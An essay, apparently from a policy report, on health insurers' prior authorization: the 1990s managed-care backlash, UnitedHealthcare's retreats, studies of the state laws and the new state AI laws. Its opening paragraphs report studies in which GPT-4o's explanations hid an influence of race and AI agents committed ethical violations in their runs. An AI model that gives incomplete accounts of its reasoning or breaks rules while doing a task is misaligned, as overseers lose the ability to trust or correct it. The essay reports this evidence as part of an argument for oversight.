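Software is much easier to test than human reviewers. Wu and colleagues ran 19,900 simulations, changing a few personal details, which is more than any human reviewer would complete. The simulations revealed an influence of race that GPT-4o's written explanations left out, so a regulator shouldn't rely on explanations alone.

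When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge records of its own runs, the models identified 247 of their 298 violations (83%) as unethical. So having a model review an agent's logs might catch most violations of this kind at little cost, though the 83% figure doesn't show how many honest runs the review would flag by mistake. The insurer would control the logs, so patients who want to inspect them would need a court or regulator to order their release.

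## Public anger and the insurers' retreat

In 1999, one of the largest American health insurers stopped most of its utilization review, although no court or regulator had ordered it to. By then the public had been angry at managed care for several years.

In late summer 1997, the Kaiser Family Foundation (now KFF) and Harvard University polled 1,204 adults by phone. *Is There a Managed Care “Backlash?”* (1997) reports that 59% of them thought managed care had made it harder for sick people to see specialists, and 61% thought it had cut the time doctors spent with patients. About half said it had made care worse for people who were sick. Preventive care was the exception, as 46% said managed care had made it easier to get and 31% said harder.

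Yet most people liked their own plans. The pollsters sorted insured people under 65 by how restrictive their coverage was.

| Type of plan | Gave own plan an A or B | Worried that the plan would put saving money first if they got sick |
|---|---|---|
| "Heavy" managed care | 64% | 61% |
| "Light" managed care | 68% | 51% |
| Traditional insurance | 76% | 34% |

The gap in worry is more than twice the gap in grades, so people seem to have objected more to how their plan might treat them later than to how it had already treated them. The fear is reasonable, because a healthy member's good experience is weak evidence of how a plan will act when a lot of money is at stake.

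It's harder to tell where these opinions came from, because people are not good judges of what influenced them. Among people who thought managed care plans did a bad job, 39% named their own experience as the main reason, 32% family or friends, and only 22% the media. But when the pollsters described cases from the news, 66% thought that HMOs held back a child's cancer treatment at least sometimes, which few of them could have known firsthand.

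Kaiser Family Foundation's *New Study of Media Coverage of Managed Care Published in Health Affairs* (1998) describes a companion analysis by Brodie, Brady and Altman of more than 2,100 stories from 1990 to mid-1997. Of these, 64% were neutral, 25% were critical and 11% were favorable. Network television was much harsher, with 55% of its stories critical, and 91% of them used an anecdote. The critical share of all stories rose from 12% in 1990 to 28% in 1997 while total coverage grew sevenfold, which implies roughly 16 times as many critical stories.

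The industry blamed the backlash on horror stories, which probably did make rare events seem common. But if a few denials cause most of the harm, a reporter who covered only typical cases would miss the most important ones.

### How members and employers responded

Few people left HMOs. Marquis, Rogowski and Escarce (2005), in *The Managed Care Backlash*, found that the HMO share of privately insured people rose from 31% in 1994 to 48% in 1998, then slipped to 45% in 2001. The HMO share of all insured people fell by one point, and in the West it kept growing. They found evidence for two explanations: many members were more satisfied than observers had thought, and many HMOs relaxed their rules to keep them.

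Under the second explanation, enrollment understates the backlash, because HMOs were often less restrictive in 2001 than in 1994. By 2000, about three-quarters of UnitedHealthcare's 6.1 million HMO members could see a specialist without a referral.

Employers strongly influenced the insurers' retreat because they chose which plans to offer. Jacobson (2003), in *Who Killed Managed Care?*, pointed out that employers wanted lower costs but also contented employees, so complaints could quickly weaken their support for strict plans. Unemployment was close to 4% in 1999, so a company that annoyed its workers risked losing them. The labor market plausibly made employers more generous, although the enrollment figures don't isolate its effect.

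### United's decision in 1999

In November 1999, UnitedHealthcare announced that doctors would no longer need its approval for most hospital admissions, tests and operations. It was then the second-largest health insurer, covering 14.5 million people. "It costs us over a hundred million dollars a year to say 'yes,'" its chief medical officer, Archelle Georgiou, told ABC, according to California Healthline's *UNITEDHEALTH*. She said the company approved more than 99% of requests.

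Press accounts gave different figures for the cost of review. The New York Times' *Big H.M.O. to Give Decisions on Care Back to Doctors* put it at $100 million a year, while the Los Angeles Times editorial *Fresh Take by an HMO* put it at $128 million. The Washington Post's *HMO to Leave Care Decisions Up to Doctors* reported that layoffs would save only $25 million. That may be compatible with the $128 million figure, because an earlier California Healthline digest said United would cut its monitoring staff by 20%, and 20% of $128 million is about $26 million. The rest of the staff moved to other work.

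The reported approval rates are harder to reconcile. The New York Times wrote that United approved nine requests in ten, which would mean ten times as many denials as Georgiou described. But in the same article, an executive at a large doctors' group said United had approved 99 of every 100 of the group's requests, so Georgiou's figure is probably right.

In *Decreasing Medical Costs*, a 2012 essay in Managed Care, Georgiou wrote that the main evidence behind the decision to drop review was the New York experiment with sham review. That experiment was a weak reason to drop review altogether, because it couldn't measure how much review deterred doctors from ordering care. United's own tests were more relevant. When it stopped requiring approval in Tennessee in 1998, medical costs fell 8%, though they should have risen if review had been deterring doctors.

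But the company reported no comparison group, and it added nurses to coordinate care at the same time. Doctors also knew that United was still watching them. They had to notify it of hospital admissions, and it compared their spending with their colleagues' and could drop expensive doctors from its network. Much of the deterrence may therefore have remained after the refusals ended.

United also still required approval for procedures that might be cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery and vein removal, and refused services that a member's contract excluded. An outside company that managed its vision care continued to require prior authorization.

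For some patients the change still made a big difference. Georgiou describes a girl named Abigail Sulerzyski, born in May 1999 with cerebral palsy, who could not see or hear and lived on formula given through a feeding tube. United had been refusing to pay for the formula. Around December it started paying, and one of its nurses began phoning Abigail's mother every month to offer help. This is one family's story, told by an executive who had championed the policy, but it shows that a 1% denial rate can include terrible decisions.

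Rival insurers were unimpressed by the announcement. In *What if They Threw a Revolution And No Health Plans Showed Up?* (Heimoff, 1999), Health Net's chief medical officer called it "a great marketing strategy" and regretted that her company hadn't thought of it first. Terry's *What's in the box?* reports that ten months later, only HealthPartners, a regional plan in Minneapolis, had gone as far. Cigna cut its list of procedures needing approval by 44% but insisted that dropping review entirely would raise costs and lower quality.

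Many doctors told Terry they had barely noticed United's change, perhaps because the company had rarely refused them anything. Some had noticed its low fees. A senior United executive said the company would use "good contracts" to control costs without review.

### Why United gave up review

United's executives said review cost more than it saved. Lee Newcomer, the company's senior vice president for health policy, told Heimoff that planning began three years before the announcement and had nothing to do with lawsuits or patients' rights bills. That timing supports his account but doesn't rule out public anger as a cause, because critical news stories had outnumbered favorable ones since at least 1993.

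Poor returns also don't explain why most rivals kept more of their utilization review. Managed care plans as a whole approved 97% of requests. In the Los Angeles Times article *Key Health Plan Halts Reviews of Doctor Decisions*, an executive at WellPoint, another large insurer, said its savings had never come from prior authorization. Yet WellPoint handed prior authorization to the medical groups it paid instead of abolishing it.

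The House had just passed a bill that would let patients sue their health plans for malpractice, and a spokesman for its sponsor said companies that left medical decisions to doctors wouldn't be liable. United's stock rose about 4.5% on the news. One analyst thought traders expected better marketing and less risk of litigation.

United probably gave up review both because the returns were low and because doing so would ease public anger and reduce the threat of lawsuits. If refusals had been saving United a billion dollars a year, bad publicity alone might not have ended them.

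### How review came back

Insurers began restoring review within about three years. Mays, Claxton and White's *Managed care rebound?* (2004) attributes the change to rising health costs and an economic slowdown. UAMS's *Driven By Rising Costs, Managed Care Plans Dust Off Practices* (2004) gives the counts from that study's interviews, which covered 56 plans in 12 metropolitan areas.

| Technique | Plans using it more | Plans using it less |
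|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization for outpatient services | 5 | None reported |
| Prior authorization for specialists | 4 | 1 |
| Prior authorization for drugs | 7 | None reported |
| Concurrent review of hospital stays | 7 | 2 |
| Retrospective review and doctor profiling | 15 | 2 |
| Higher deductibles and copayments | 35 | None reported |

Most plans preferred to charge patients more, and those that restored review often chose kinds patients were less likely to notice. The new prior authorization rules were often milder than the old ones and targeted services with little clinical benefit, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Health Plans Implement Cost Containment Strategies*.

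Public resistance had weakened by then. ThinkAdvisor's *Managed Care Backlash Seen Easing Up* (2004) quotes Claudia Schur, who had researched consumers' attitudes and thought they were softening because people were "feeling the pinch" of higher costs. In June 2004 the Supreme Court shielded employer plans from many state lawsuits. That ruling may have encouraged insurers to go further, but it came too late to explain the changes of 2002 and 2003.

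United reversed its policy in 2012. In documents that Mathews (2012) obtained for *Remember Managed Care?*, the company told employers that prior authorization would generally replace care coordination over the next 18 months. Employers were asking for stricter controls again. In medical claims that the American Medical Association (AMA) analyzed, the share involving prior authorization had risen 23% in a year, to 4.7%. Insurers still approved nearly all requests, denying only 4.9% in 2011, according to a company that handled them for doctors.

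Georgiou, who had left United, blamed measurement. An insurer that refuses a hip replacement can record a saving of four hospital days and about $22,000. If a nurse prevents a blood clot by making sure a patient takes a drug, nobody can show that the clot would otherwise have happened. An employer comparing the two programs therefore sees a large saving only from the one that refuses care. She added that higher prices explained two-thirds of the growth in United's medical costs in 2009, so review targeted the smaller part of that growth.

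This is a clear case of a proxy objective displacing the real one because it was easier to count, though Georgiou was defending a program she had helped create. There were also good reasons for some of the new rules. In 2015 United began requiring approval for most hysterectomies after doctors learned that a device used in some of them could spread hidden cancer, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealthcare Tightens Controls On Coverage Of Hysterectomies* (2015).

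The first retreat was temporary mainly because it was voluntary. United had kept its notification system and its data on doctors, so it could restart review without rebuilding everything, and it had little reason not to once employers cared more about premiums than complaints. By 2026, 99% of Medicare Advantage members needed prior authorization for at least some services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As prior authorization requirements expand, consumers need help fighting denials*.

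### The second retreat

In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. After the killing, many people voiced anger at health insurers. According to Moneywise's *Major US health provider drops prior authorization for 30% of services*, shareholders later sued the company, alleging it had misrepresented how much the backlash was hurting its business. In a KFF poll in January 2026, seven in ten insured adults called prior authorization a burden.

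Dozens of insurers signed a pledge in June 2025 to require fewer prior authorizations, honor existing approvals when patients change plans, and answer most requests in real time by 2027. Doctors had reason to doubt them because, as the AMA's president pointed out, the industry had agreed to key reforms seven years earlier and the burden of prior authorization had grown since.

The main reported result is an 11% reduction in prior authorizations, or 6.5 million fewer. Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026) attributes the figure to two insurance trade groups' survey of their own members. AHIP, one of those groups, wrote in a fact sheet that the changes "will result in" that many fewer authorizations during 2026, so in April the figure was at least partly a forecast.

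The numbers are also hard to reconcile with other data. AHIP says the cut in Medicare Advantage is more than 15%. Those plans made nearly 53 million decisions in 2024, so a 15% cut would be about 8 million, more than the 6.5 million the trade groups claim for all types of insurance combined. The trade groups must be leaving out some plans or counting requests differently.

Doctors haven't reported much relief. *Health plans report 11% reduction in prior authorization* (Myshko, 2026) quotes the AMA's reply that physicians still complete 39 requests a week. An 11% cut would remove only about four or five requests a week, so both claims could be true. By July, some insurers said they wouldn't carry out every part of the pledge, according to *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026). Representative Greg Murphy, a Republican physician who had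 helped announce the pledge, said it had "no teeth."

United made the largest single promise in May 2026, when it said it would end prior authorization by the end of the year for 30% of the services that required it, including some outpatient surgery and heart ultrasounds. Only 2% of United's covered services needed approval, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealthcare to cut prior authorization for 30% of services*, so the cut affects about 0.6% of covered services. Later that month UnitedHealthcare (2026) promised to remove two-thirds of its prior authorization requirements for children.

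In *PR STUNT* (2026), the former insurance executive Wendell Potter examined the lists behind the 30% cut. He estimates that their roughly 1,700 entries include only 800 to 1,000 different billing codes, because many codes appear on several lists. Most cancer drug regimens and other expensive drugs still need approval, and United added requirements for some genetic tests on the day the cuts took effect. Potter is a harsh critic of the industry, but anyone can check the lists. His 0.6% figure may understate the benefit, since the services that need approval tend to be expensive and important to patients.

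United had earlier reported cutting prior authorizations by nearly 20% in 2023 and set a goal of another 10% for 2025, according to UnitedHealthcare's *Streamlining the prior authorization process for a better health care experience*. If all three cuts applied to the same total and the company added nothing back, it would now require about half as many authorizations as in early 2023. The company could show whether this happened by publishing how many requests it receives each year.

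It could also publish an independent check of its denials. A company audit in November found minor problems in how United writes its medical policies but didn't examine how reviewers apply them (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

Pressure from employers may matter more this time. LaPointe (2026) reports in *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* that Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies agreed in October to reform prior authorization in the plans they fund themselves. Employers' demands helped bring review back in 2012, so it is encouraging that they now support reducing it. They could change their minds again if premiums keep rising.

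### Whether the cost of reviewing still matters

When United denied 1% of requests, each denial had to save enough to cover 100 reviews. At the illustrative cost of $40 per review, that was at least $4,000, leaving deterrence aside. At 5 cents per review, it would be only $5. United also denies more now. It says it approves just over 93% of requests, so each denial has to cover only about 14 reviews, or 70 cents at 5 cents each. Appeals and the physician who signs the denial would add to that, but where software does the reviews, the expense that made review look foolish in 1999 is mostly gone.

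Insurers are nonetheless shortening their lists of services that need prior approval, just as review gets cheaper. This suggests that something other than cost is restraining them, most likely public anger. The evidence is weak so far, because an insurer gives up little by exempting services it nearly always approves. It can also move its checking to a stage that the pledge doesn't emphasize, such as automatic cuts to doctors' bills after treatment. A better measure of restraint would be the share of care that an insurer reviews at any stage.

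AI could also weaken public pressure. In 1999, United eventually approved almost all of the requests that annoyed doctors, so even doctors who were rarely refused had a reason to complain. If software approves those requests in seconds, most doctors will lose their main grievance. The remaining complaints would come from patients whose requests were refused. These patients are fewer, often very sick, and poorly placed to organize. An insurer could still refuse as much care as it does now, even if it kept every promise about speed.

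## State and federal rules: the 1990s laws and the new AI laws

UnitedHealthcare could bring prior authorization back in 2012 because it had dropped the requirement voluntarily. State legislatures had also passed rules that insurers could not abandon when employers started worrying about premiums again. Pinkovskiy (2014), in *The Impact of the Political Response to the Managed Care Backlash*, counts about 750 of these rules by 2005, or roughly 15 per state, most from 1996 to 2001. These rules are probably the best guide to the effects of the new state laws on insurers' AI.

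### Four kinds of managed care law

Access laws let patients see a specialist without a referral, for example, or keep an out-of-network doctor during a long illness. Appeals laws required a procedure for challenging denials, and some states made insurers liable for the harm a denial caused. Contract laws limited how insurers could choose and pay doctors. An "any willing provider" law, for instance, made a plan accept any doctor who agreed to the plan's terms. Benefit laws required insurers to cover particular care, such as diabetes supplies or reconstructive surgery after cancer.

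Minimum maternity stays were the best-known benefit laws. They typically guaranteed 48 hours in hospital after a vaginal birth and 96 after a cesarean, and Congress set the same minimums nationally in 1996. A rule like this is hard to evade because the insurer makes no medical judgment about the second night and anyone can easily check whether it complied. But it protects patients in only one situation. The legal reference site USLegal describes a state that guaranteed these stays, along with 48 hours after a mastectomy, but had no independent review of denials and no limits on paying doctors to restrict care. A woman there had much less protection if her plan refused her a heart operation.

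States differed a lot in how much they regulated. *State Approaches on Selected Patient Protections*, a March 1999 General Accounting Office report, compared 15 states that together had about two-thirds of the country's HMO members. California and Minnesota had rules on all seven protections it looked at, which included emergency care, access to specialists and what doctors could tell their patients, while Colorado had rules on three.

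ERISA exempted self-insured employer plans, which had about 56 million members, from these state laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Patient Protection and Managed Care*. Only Congress could extend the protections to everyone. The House and the Senate each passed a patients' bill of rights in the 2001–02 session, but they never agreed on a common version.

Some insurers wanted national rules. *Managed Care* reported that Kaiser Permanente and two other nonprofit HMOs worked with consumer groups on a set of principles and complained that competitors "not bound by the same standards" could undercut them. This is a good argument, because a plan that pays for expensive care has to charge more than a rival that refuses it, and a rule that binds both removes the rival's advantage.

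### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Impacts of managed care patient protection laws on health services utilization*, Sloan, Rattliff and Hall (2005) looked for the laws' effects on patients. They used three waves of a national household survey from 1996–97 to 2000–01, with 149,688 adults in 48 states and the District of Columbia. Hall compiled the laws from the original texts and had three to five regulators in each state check them. They used fixed effects to remove lasting differences between places, so the estimates come from what changed when a state passed a law.

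The laws had little or no effect on people's use of care, their satisfaction or their trust, both overall and among HMO members, people in poor health and people with low incomes. The only statistically significant results were for emergency room visits in the full sample and trust in doctors among people with low incomes. Sloan and colleagues warn that these could be chance findings. If they had run 40 independent tests, for example, they could have expected two significant results by chance.

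The study could easily have missed a large benefit to a few people. Suppose a law prevents a refusal for one member in 200, and each of those members is 40 points more satisfied on a scale of 100. Average satisfaction rises by 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between states. But the result is evidence against the claim that the laws transformed managed care for the typical member.

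Pinkovskiy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied spending instead. He reasoned that limits on managed care's cost controls could raise spending only where those controls had been working. The laws should therefore have mattered most in states where many people belonged to HMOs in 1995, before most of the laws passed. Using data from 1995 to 2005, he estimated how much faster health spending grew each year as a share of a state's economy:

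**extra growth, in percentage points = number of laws × (0.119 × HMO share − 0.007)**

In the average state, with about 15 laws and 14.5% of people in HMOs, this comes to 0.16 points a year. With the same number of laws, it would be about 0.44 points at 30% HMO enrollment and roughly zero at 5%.

Health spending was 13.48% of the American economy in 2005, and Pinkovskiy estimated that it would have been 11.52% without the laws and the politics behind them. The difference was about $235 billion that year. He found little benefit to average health. Deaths among people under 65 did not fall, and the estimated rise was close to statistically significant. However, fewer people said they had quit a job because of their health, so people with chronic illnesses may have benefited.

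The $235 billion estimate is less certain than it sounds. Its confidence interval excludes zero only at the 90% level. The estimate also implies that the backlash explains more than the entire rise in health spending's share of the economy after 2000. States with many HMOs had held costs down the most, so their costs had the most room to rise when employers everywhere started demanding less restrictive plans. That rise would look much like an effect of the laws.

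Pinkovskiy has some good answers to this objection. States with more HMOs did not pass significantly more laws: Texas and Kentucky passed many, while California and Massachusetts passed fewer. His result also held up when he allowed each state its own trend, and when he used only the variation in laws that came from shifts in the power of parties and interest groups. It seems likely that the backlash raised spending, but probably by less than his central estimate. (A later version of the study appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2020.)

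### How both studies could be right

Spending is price multiplied by use, and Sloan and colleagues did not measure prices. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (1998) explained that a plan with many members can drive down fees because doctors want to join its network. Suppose a plan promises a surgeon more patients in return for charging $1,200 for an operation instead of $1,500. If a new law lets every surgeon into the network, the plan can no longer promise those patients, and the fee goes back up to $1,500. Patients have the same operations, so a survey would show no change in use, but spending on those operations rises 25%.

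Pinkovskiy's other results fit this explanation. Pay in health care rose in response to the backlash, but employment rose significantly only in hospitals. Of the four kinds of law, those on contracts between insurers and doctors seem to have mattered most. If much of the extra money went into higher fees, there is no reason to expect it made patients healthier.

The direct effect on members can also differ from the effect on the whole market. Doctors tend to treat all their privately insured patients alike, and other insurers had been imitating HMOs to compete with them on price. When HMOs relaxed their rules, other plans could too, including the self-insured plans that the laws did not cover. Insurers may also have changed their rules early to prevent a tougher law. Pinkovskiy therefore treats the number of laws as a measure of political pressure and does not claim that the laws themselves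 caused the whole effect.

The two studies still partly disagree, because Pinkovskiy also found a moderate rise in hospital days. The last survey Sloan and colleagues used was from 2000–01, when many of the laws were new, so some of the change may have come after it.

If this reading is right, most patients noticed little effect from the rules about procedure, but rules about contracts moved a lot of money. Nearly all of the new AI laws regulate procedure.

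### What the AI laws require

The first of the well-known AI laws, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and allows only a licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues to do so. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool," so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI.

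Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from the industry group RISE, lists seven more in 2026 and counts over a dozen states with rules of some kind. The states include conservative Alabama and liberal Washington, and polling helps explain the support across party lines. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters, including majorities in both parties, said they were very or extremely concerned about AI, KFF Health News reports.

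Most of the requirements have an older counterpart.

| Requirement | Example from the AI laws | Closest older rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician sign-off | Washington: only a licensed professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary | California's earlier ban on such denials by anyone else |
| Individual data | Alabama: decisions must reflect the patient's own history and circumstances | None; benefit mandates set one minimum for everyone |
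| Disclosure | Nebraska: insurers must tell doctors and members that they use AI | 1990s rules on what plans must tell members |
| Audit | Texas: the insurance commissioner may inspect the software at any time | California's periodic on-site inspections of health plans |
| Results | Maryland: insurers must report denials every quarter | 1990s report cards on health plans |

Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, which many states copied. Since January 2024, these rules have allowed plans to use algorithms but required them to base each decision on the individual patient and to have a professional with relevant expertise review any denial based on medical necessity. In late 2024, the Biden administration proposed also requiring automated systems to provide services equitably. The Trump administration left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

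According to KFF, federal Medicaid rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make any decision to deny care, but they do not mention AI. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a 2023 model from the NAIC. The guidance reminds insurers that existing laws apply to decisions made with AI, and that regulators can ask how insurers tested a system.

### Whether a clinician's signature protects patients

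Nearly all of these laws require a clinician to approve denials. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, call this the principle that unites them. This requirement also has the most history of any in these laws, and that history is discouraging.

A law that required only a clinician's signature on denials would have changed nothing in these four cases. Linda Peeno was a licensed physician, and so were the Cigna doctors who signed denials in 1.2 seconds each. UnitedHealth says physicians decided the nH Predict cases, and Medicare's WISeR pilot already requires a clinician to review every denial.

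California's law goes further by specifying what a reviewer must consider. The state already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and SB 1120 requires them to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Washington's law lists similar factors.

Other laws set a lower bar. In Iowa, AI may do the first review of a request but may not be the "sole basis" for denying it. An insurer could argue that it meets this rule if a nurse glances at the request after the software recommends a denial. Utah requires reviewers to use independent medical judgment, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). That is a better standard, but a regulator can't observe someone's judgment. It could check how long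 reviewers spent on each file, whether they opened the medical record, and how often they disagreed with the software. It could also add test files with a wrong recommendation and count how many the reviewers caught. Without checks like these, automation bias could lead reviewers to accept the software's recommendations even when they are wrong.

An insurer may also be able to avoid sign-off by giving a different reason for the denial. KFF notes that almost all of the laws apply to decisions about medical necessity, but not necessarily to administrative ones, such as whether the contract excludes the service. Peeno says Humana used a contract loophole to refuse the heart operation. Software that can read a whole contract in seconds would be good at finding such loopholes.

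### What sign-off costs the insurer

Sign-off could still protect patients indirectly by making denials more expensive. The invented insurer described earlier receives 1,000 requests for a service, denies 50, deters another 30 and spends $1,000 on appeals. The table shows how much the service has to cost before reviewing it saves the insurer money, if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour.

| How the insurer reviews requests | Review pays if the service costs more than |
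|---|---|
| Software alone, at 5 cents a request | $14 |
| Software, and a doctor signs each denial in 1.2 seconds | $14 |
| Software, and a doctor spends 10 minutes on each denial | $30 |
| Staff review every request, at $40 each | $539 |

Even a careful sign-off rule restores very little of the old cost barrier, because the doctor reads only the 50 files the software picks out, while staff once had to read all 1,000. If the doctor often disagreed with the software, the price above which review saves the insurer money would rise somewhat. For example, if the software flagged 100 requests and the doctor rejected half of its recommendations, review would save money on services costing more than about $47, so the insurer would still gain by reviewing a $90 blood test.

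### The case for requiring a clinician

Critics of required sign-off tend to overlook one advantage: because the rule applies only to denials, a clinician can turn the software's denial into an approval but never the reverse. A careless clinician leaves the patient roughly where software alone would have, and one who wrongly overturns a denial makes the insurer pay for useless care. The patient's main risk is a longer wait for an answer.

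A signature also gives the doctor and the patient someone to hold responsible. In California, the letter to the doctor must include the name and direct phone number of the professional who made the decision. Washington insurers must disclose the reviewer's credentials and specialty to the patient as well. A named reviewer could lose their license and may eventually testify, as Peeno did.

The AI laws also came before most insurers were using AI to deny care. Among insurers selling individual coverage, 68% told the NAIC that they were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, but only 12% to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. A ban on fully automated denials therefore doesn't constrain most insurers today, but it could matter a lot if they later want more capable models to issue denials.

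### Who gains from required review

A law that requires professionals to review AI decisions can serve the professionals more than the patients. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models this problem mathematically for clinical AI, such as software that reads X-rays. Doctors in the model support AI that makes their paid work faster, but oppose it once it replaces enough of that work. Their lobbying influences how many human reviews the rules require for each case.

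The number of reviews exceeds what patients would choose by θ/(λc), where θ is the doctor's profit on each review, λ is the weight the policymaker gives to patients, and c measures how quickly patients lose out as the number of reviews moves away from what they would choose. Doubling the profit per review doubles the excess. For example, the policymaker might pay for AI to read an X-ray and still require a radiologist's report that adds less to the patient's health than it costs.

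Some real behavior fits the model. In 2020, radiologists' professional bodies told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation. They also had a respectable medical reason, since the software's performance varied between hospitals. Fooken and colleagues cite studies of an older kind of required review, in which a doctor supervises another professional. One study found no evidence that deaths or complications rose after states let nurse anesthetists work without a doctor's supervision.

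The argument is weaker for insurance denials because it depends on reviewers earning a fee for each review. When pay is fixed and extra reviews only take up time, the model predicts that lobbying will instead push required review below what patients would choose. An insurer pays for its own reviewers, so it has reason to want fewer of them. Contract reviewers on hourly pay would gain from more reviewing, but they have much less political influence than insurers.

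Doctors who treat patients have a different interest in sign-off laws, because they can bill for each service that a law stops an insurer from denying. This gives them a reason to oppose wrongful denials, but also denials of useless services. Doctors' groups had the same interest in the 1990s. The AMA persistently supported a federal patients' bill of rights, which Jacobson thought would help restore physicians' autonomy, and Pinkovskiy's results suggest that the state laws raised medical pay. The AI laws may still be good, but doctors' interest in them is a reason to judge them by whether they reduce wrongful denials rather than by whether doctors like them.

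The argument would apply more strongly if states required a person to check approvals. Most states have sensibly not done so. Indiana's law comes closest. It bars insurers from using AI as the only basis for paying a claim at a lower level, and it bars doctors from submitting AI-written claims unless they or a billing professional have reviewed them. The review requirement guarantees some paid work for billing staff, though it may also catch some of the inflated diagnoses that software finds.

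### Individual data

Several states forbid software from basing a decision "solely" on a group dataset. The rule would stop an insurer from giving every hip-fracture patient 17 days of nursing care just because that is the average.

The rule against relying "solely" on group data probably would not stop nH Predict, which starts from the patient's own details. Its forecast is individual in that it varies with those details, but patients with the same inputs can still need very different lengths of stay. Every statistical forecast combines facts about one person with data about a group, so the word "solely" excludes only crude tools that ignore the patient's details.

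A better rule would require vendors to report how far off their forecasts typically are, and would bar insurers from ending coverage on the forecast date when the typical error is several days. California and Colorado require periodic accuracy checks, which could develop into such a rule if regulators asked for the results.

### Disclosure and reporting

Telling patients that an insurer uses AI does little for them, since most can't switch insurers until the next enrollment period and wouldn't know which use of AI to avoid. Disclosure to regulators is more useful, and states differ widely in what they require. Georgia's law doesn't explicitly require insurers to tell members or doctors anything about AI. Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics starting in 2027, and to disclose how they use AI.

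Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI "aided." This percentage is a poor measure of harm. Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests. AI aids 90% of the first insurer's denials, and 50 of the 1,000 are wrongful. AI aids 10% of the second insurer's denials, and 200 of the 1,000 are wrongful. The second insurer looks better on Washington's measure but makes four times as many wrongful denials. The percentage also depends on whether a tool that highlights passages in a record counts as aiding the denial.

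Maryland's 2026 law requires insurers to report every quarter how many denials they issued, for which type of service, and whether they used AI or other software. The commissioner may investigate a significant increase. Reporting by type of service matters most because an overall rate can hide a jump like the one in UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing denials. Those denials were in Medicare Advantage plans, which Maryland can't regulate, but a similar federal rule would have revealed the change within months.

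Maryland's approach has two gaps. A count of denials means little without the number of requests, because an insurer that gains members will deny more requests even if its standards stay the same. And a trigger based on increases in denials won't flag an insurer that has always denied too many requests.

### What the AI laws leave out

KFF sorts the states' requirements into seven groups, which cover the topics above along with privacy and discrimination. None covers what the software is designed to maximize or how its vendor earns money. The 1990s laws did address people's financial incentives. California barred plans from paying claims reviewers by the number of services they denied, and many states limited how insurers could pay doctors. Of the 1990s laws, these contract rules seem to have had the largest effects.

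An equivalent rule for AI would bar insurers from paying a software vendor a share of the savings from denials, and from training a model to score well on savings. It would be easier to enforce than a rule about independent judgment, because a regulator can read a contract. But a vendor paid a flat fee has less reason to get better at finding waste. A state could instead allow such payments but base them on denials that independent doctors have confirmed.

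The laws also mostly let insurers define medical necessity. Frankford saw this problem in 1999, when procedural reforms also dominated the agenda. He and his colleagues argued that procedures cannot help patients while insurers have broad power to set the standard the procedures apply. They wanted Congress to write the standard into ERISA. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, makes a similar complaint about the AI laws, and adds that most do not require neutral experts to test the software before insurers use it.

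Oliva proposes regulating coverage software as a product in a forthcoming article that Monahan (2026) reviews in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. Each state would create an office of data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers. A vendor would have to validate its algorithm with this office before selling it, and the office would keep monitoring it afterward. Patients could sue over violations. Oliva would consider it "a regulatory success" if validation made a clinically unsound algorithm too expensive to market.

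The proposal is modeled on how the FDA handles high-risk medical devices. Oliva has also argued that the FDA could do the job itself, or that Congress could amend the law to make the agency's authority explicit, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*.

Regulating the vendor is also a way around ERISA. States can't tell a self-insured employer how to review claims, but they can set safety standards for products that employers happen to buy. Oliva acknowledges that courts might not accept this distinction. If they don't, Monahan notes, a state law could still cover other kinds of plans, such as those for state and local government workers. That would leave a large gap, since most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

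Product testing can also miss the effect of an insurer's settings. An insurer can set a validated tool to a stricter threshold for flagging requests, which changes how many patients the insurer refuses without changing the product. A rule that applies only to vendors would not cover this. The office would need to validate the tool at particular settings and require insurers to report the ones they use.

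### Federal moves against state AI laws

States may lose some of these powers. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget law. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" rules. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in 2026 the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws.

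An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the larger threat comes from Congress and the courts. The administration's proposal would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. In May 2026, KFF wrote that it was unclear whether rules on insurers' AI would survive. The dispute has divided both parties, according to PYMNTS.

A state law's wording could strongly affect how well it withstands the new federal policy. Most of the current laws amend older statutes on utilization review, so states can defend them as ordinary insurance regulation, which has traditionally been their job. Oliva's product law would be harder to defend because it regulates AI software as such, and the administration also wants to stop states from penalizing AI developers for their customers' unlawful conduct. A law aimed at vendors might cover self-insured employers, which a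 law aimed at insurers can't do, but the Justice Department could challenge it more easily.

### Finding out whether the laws work

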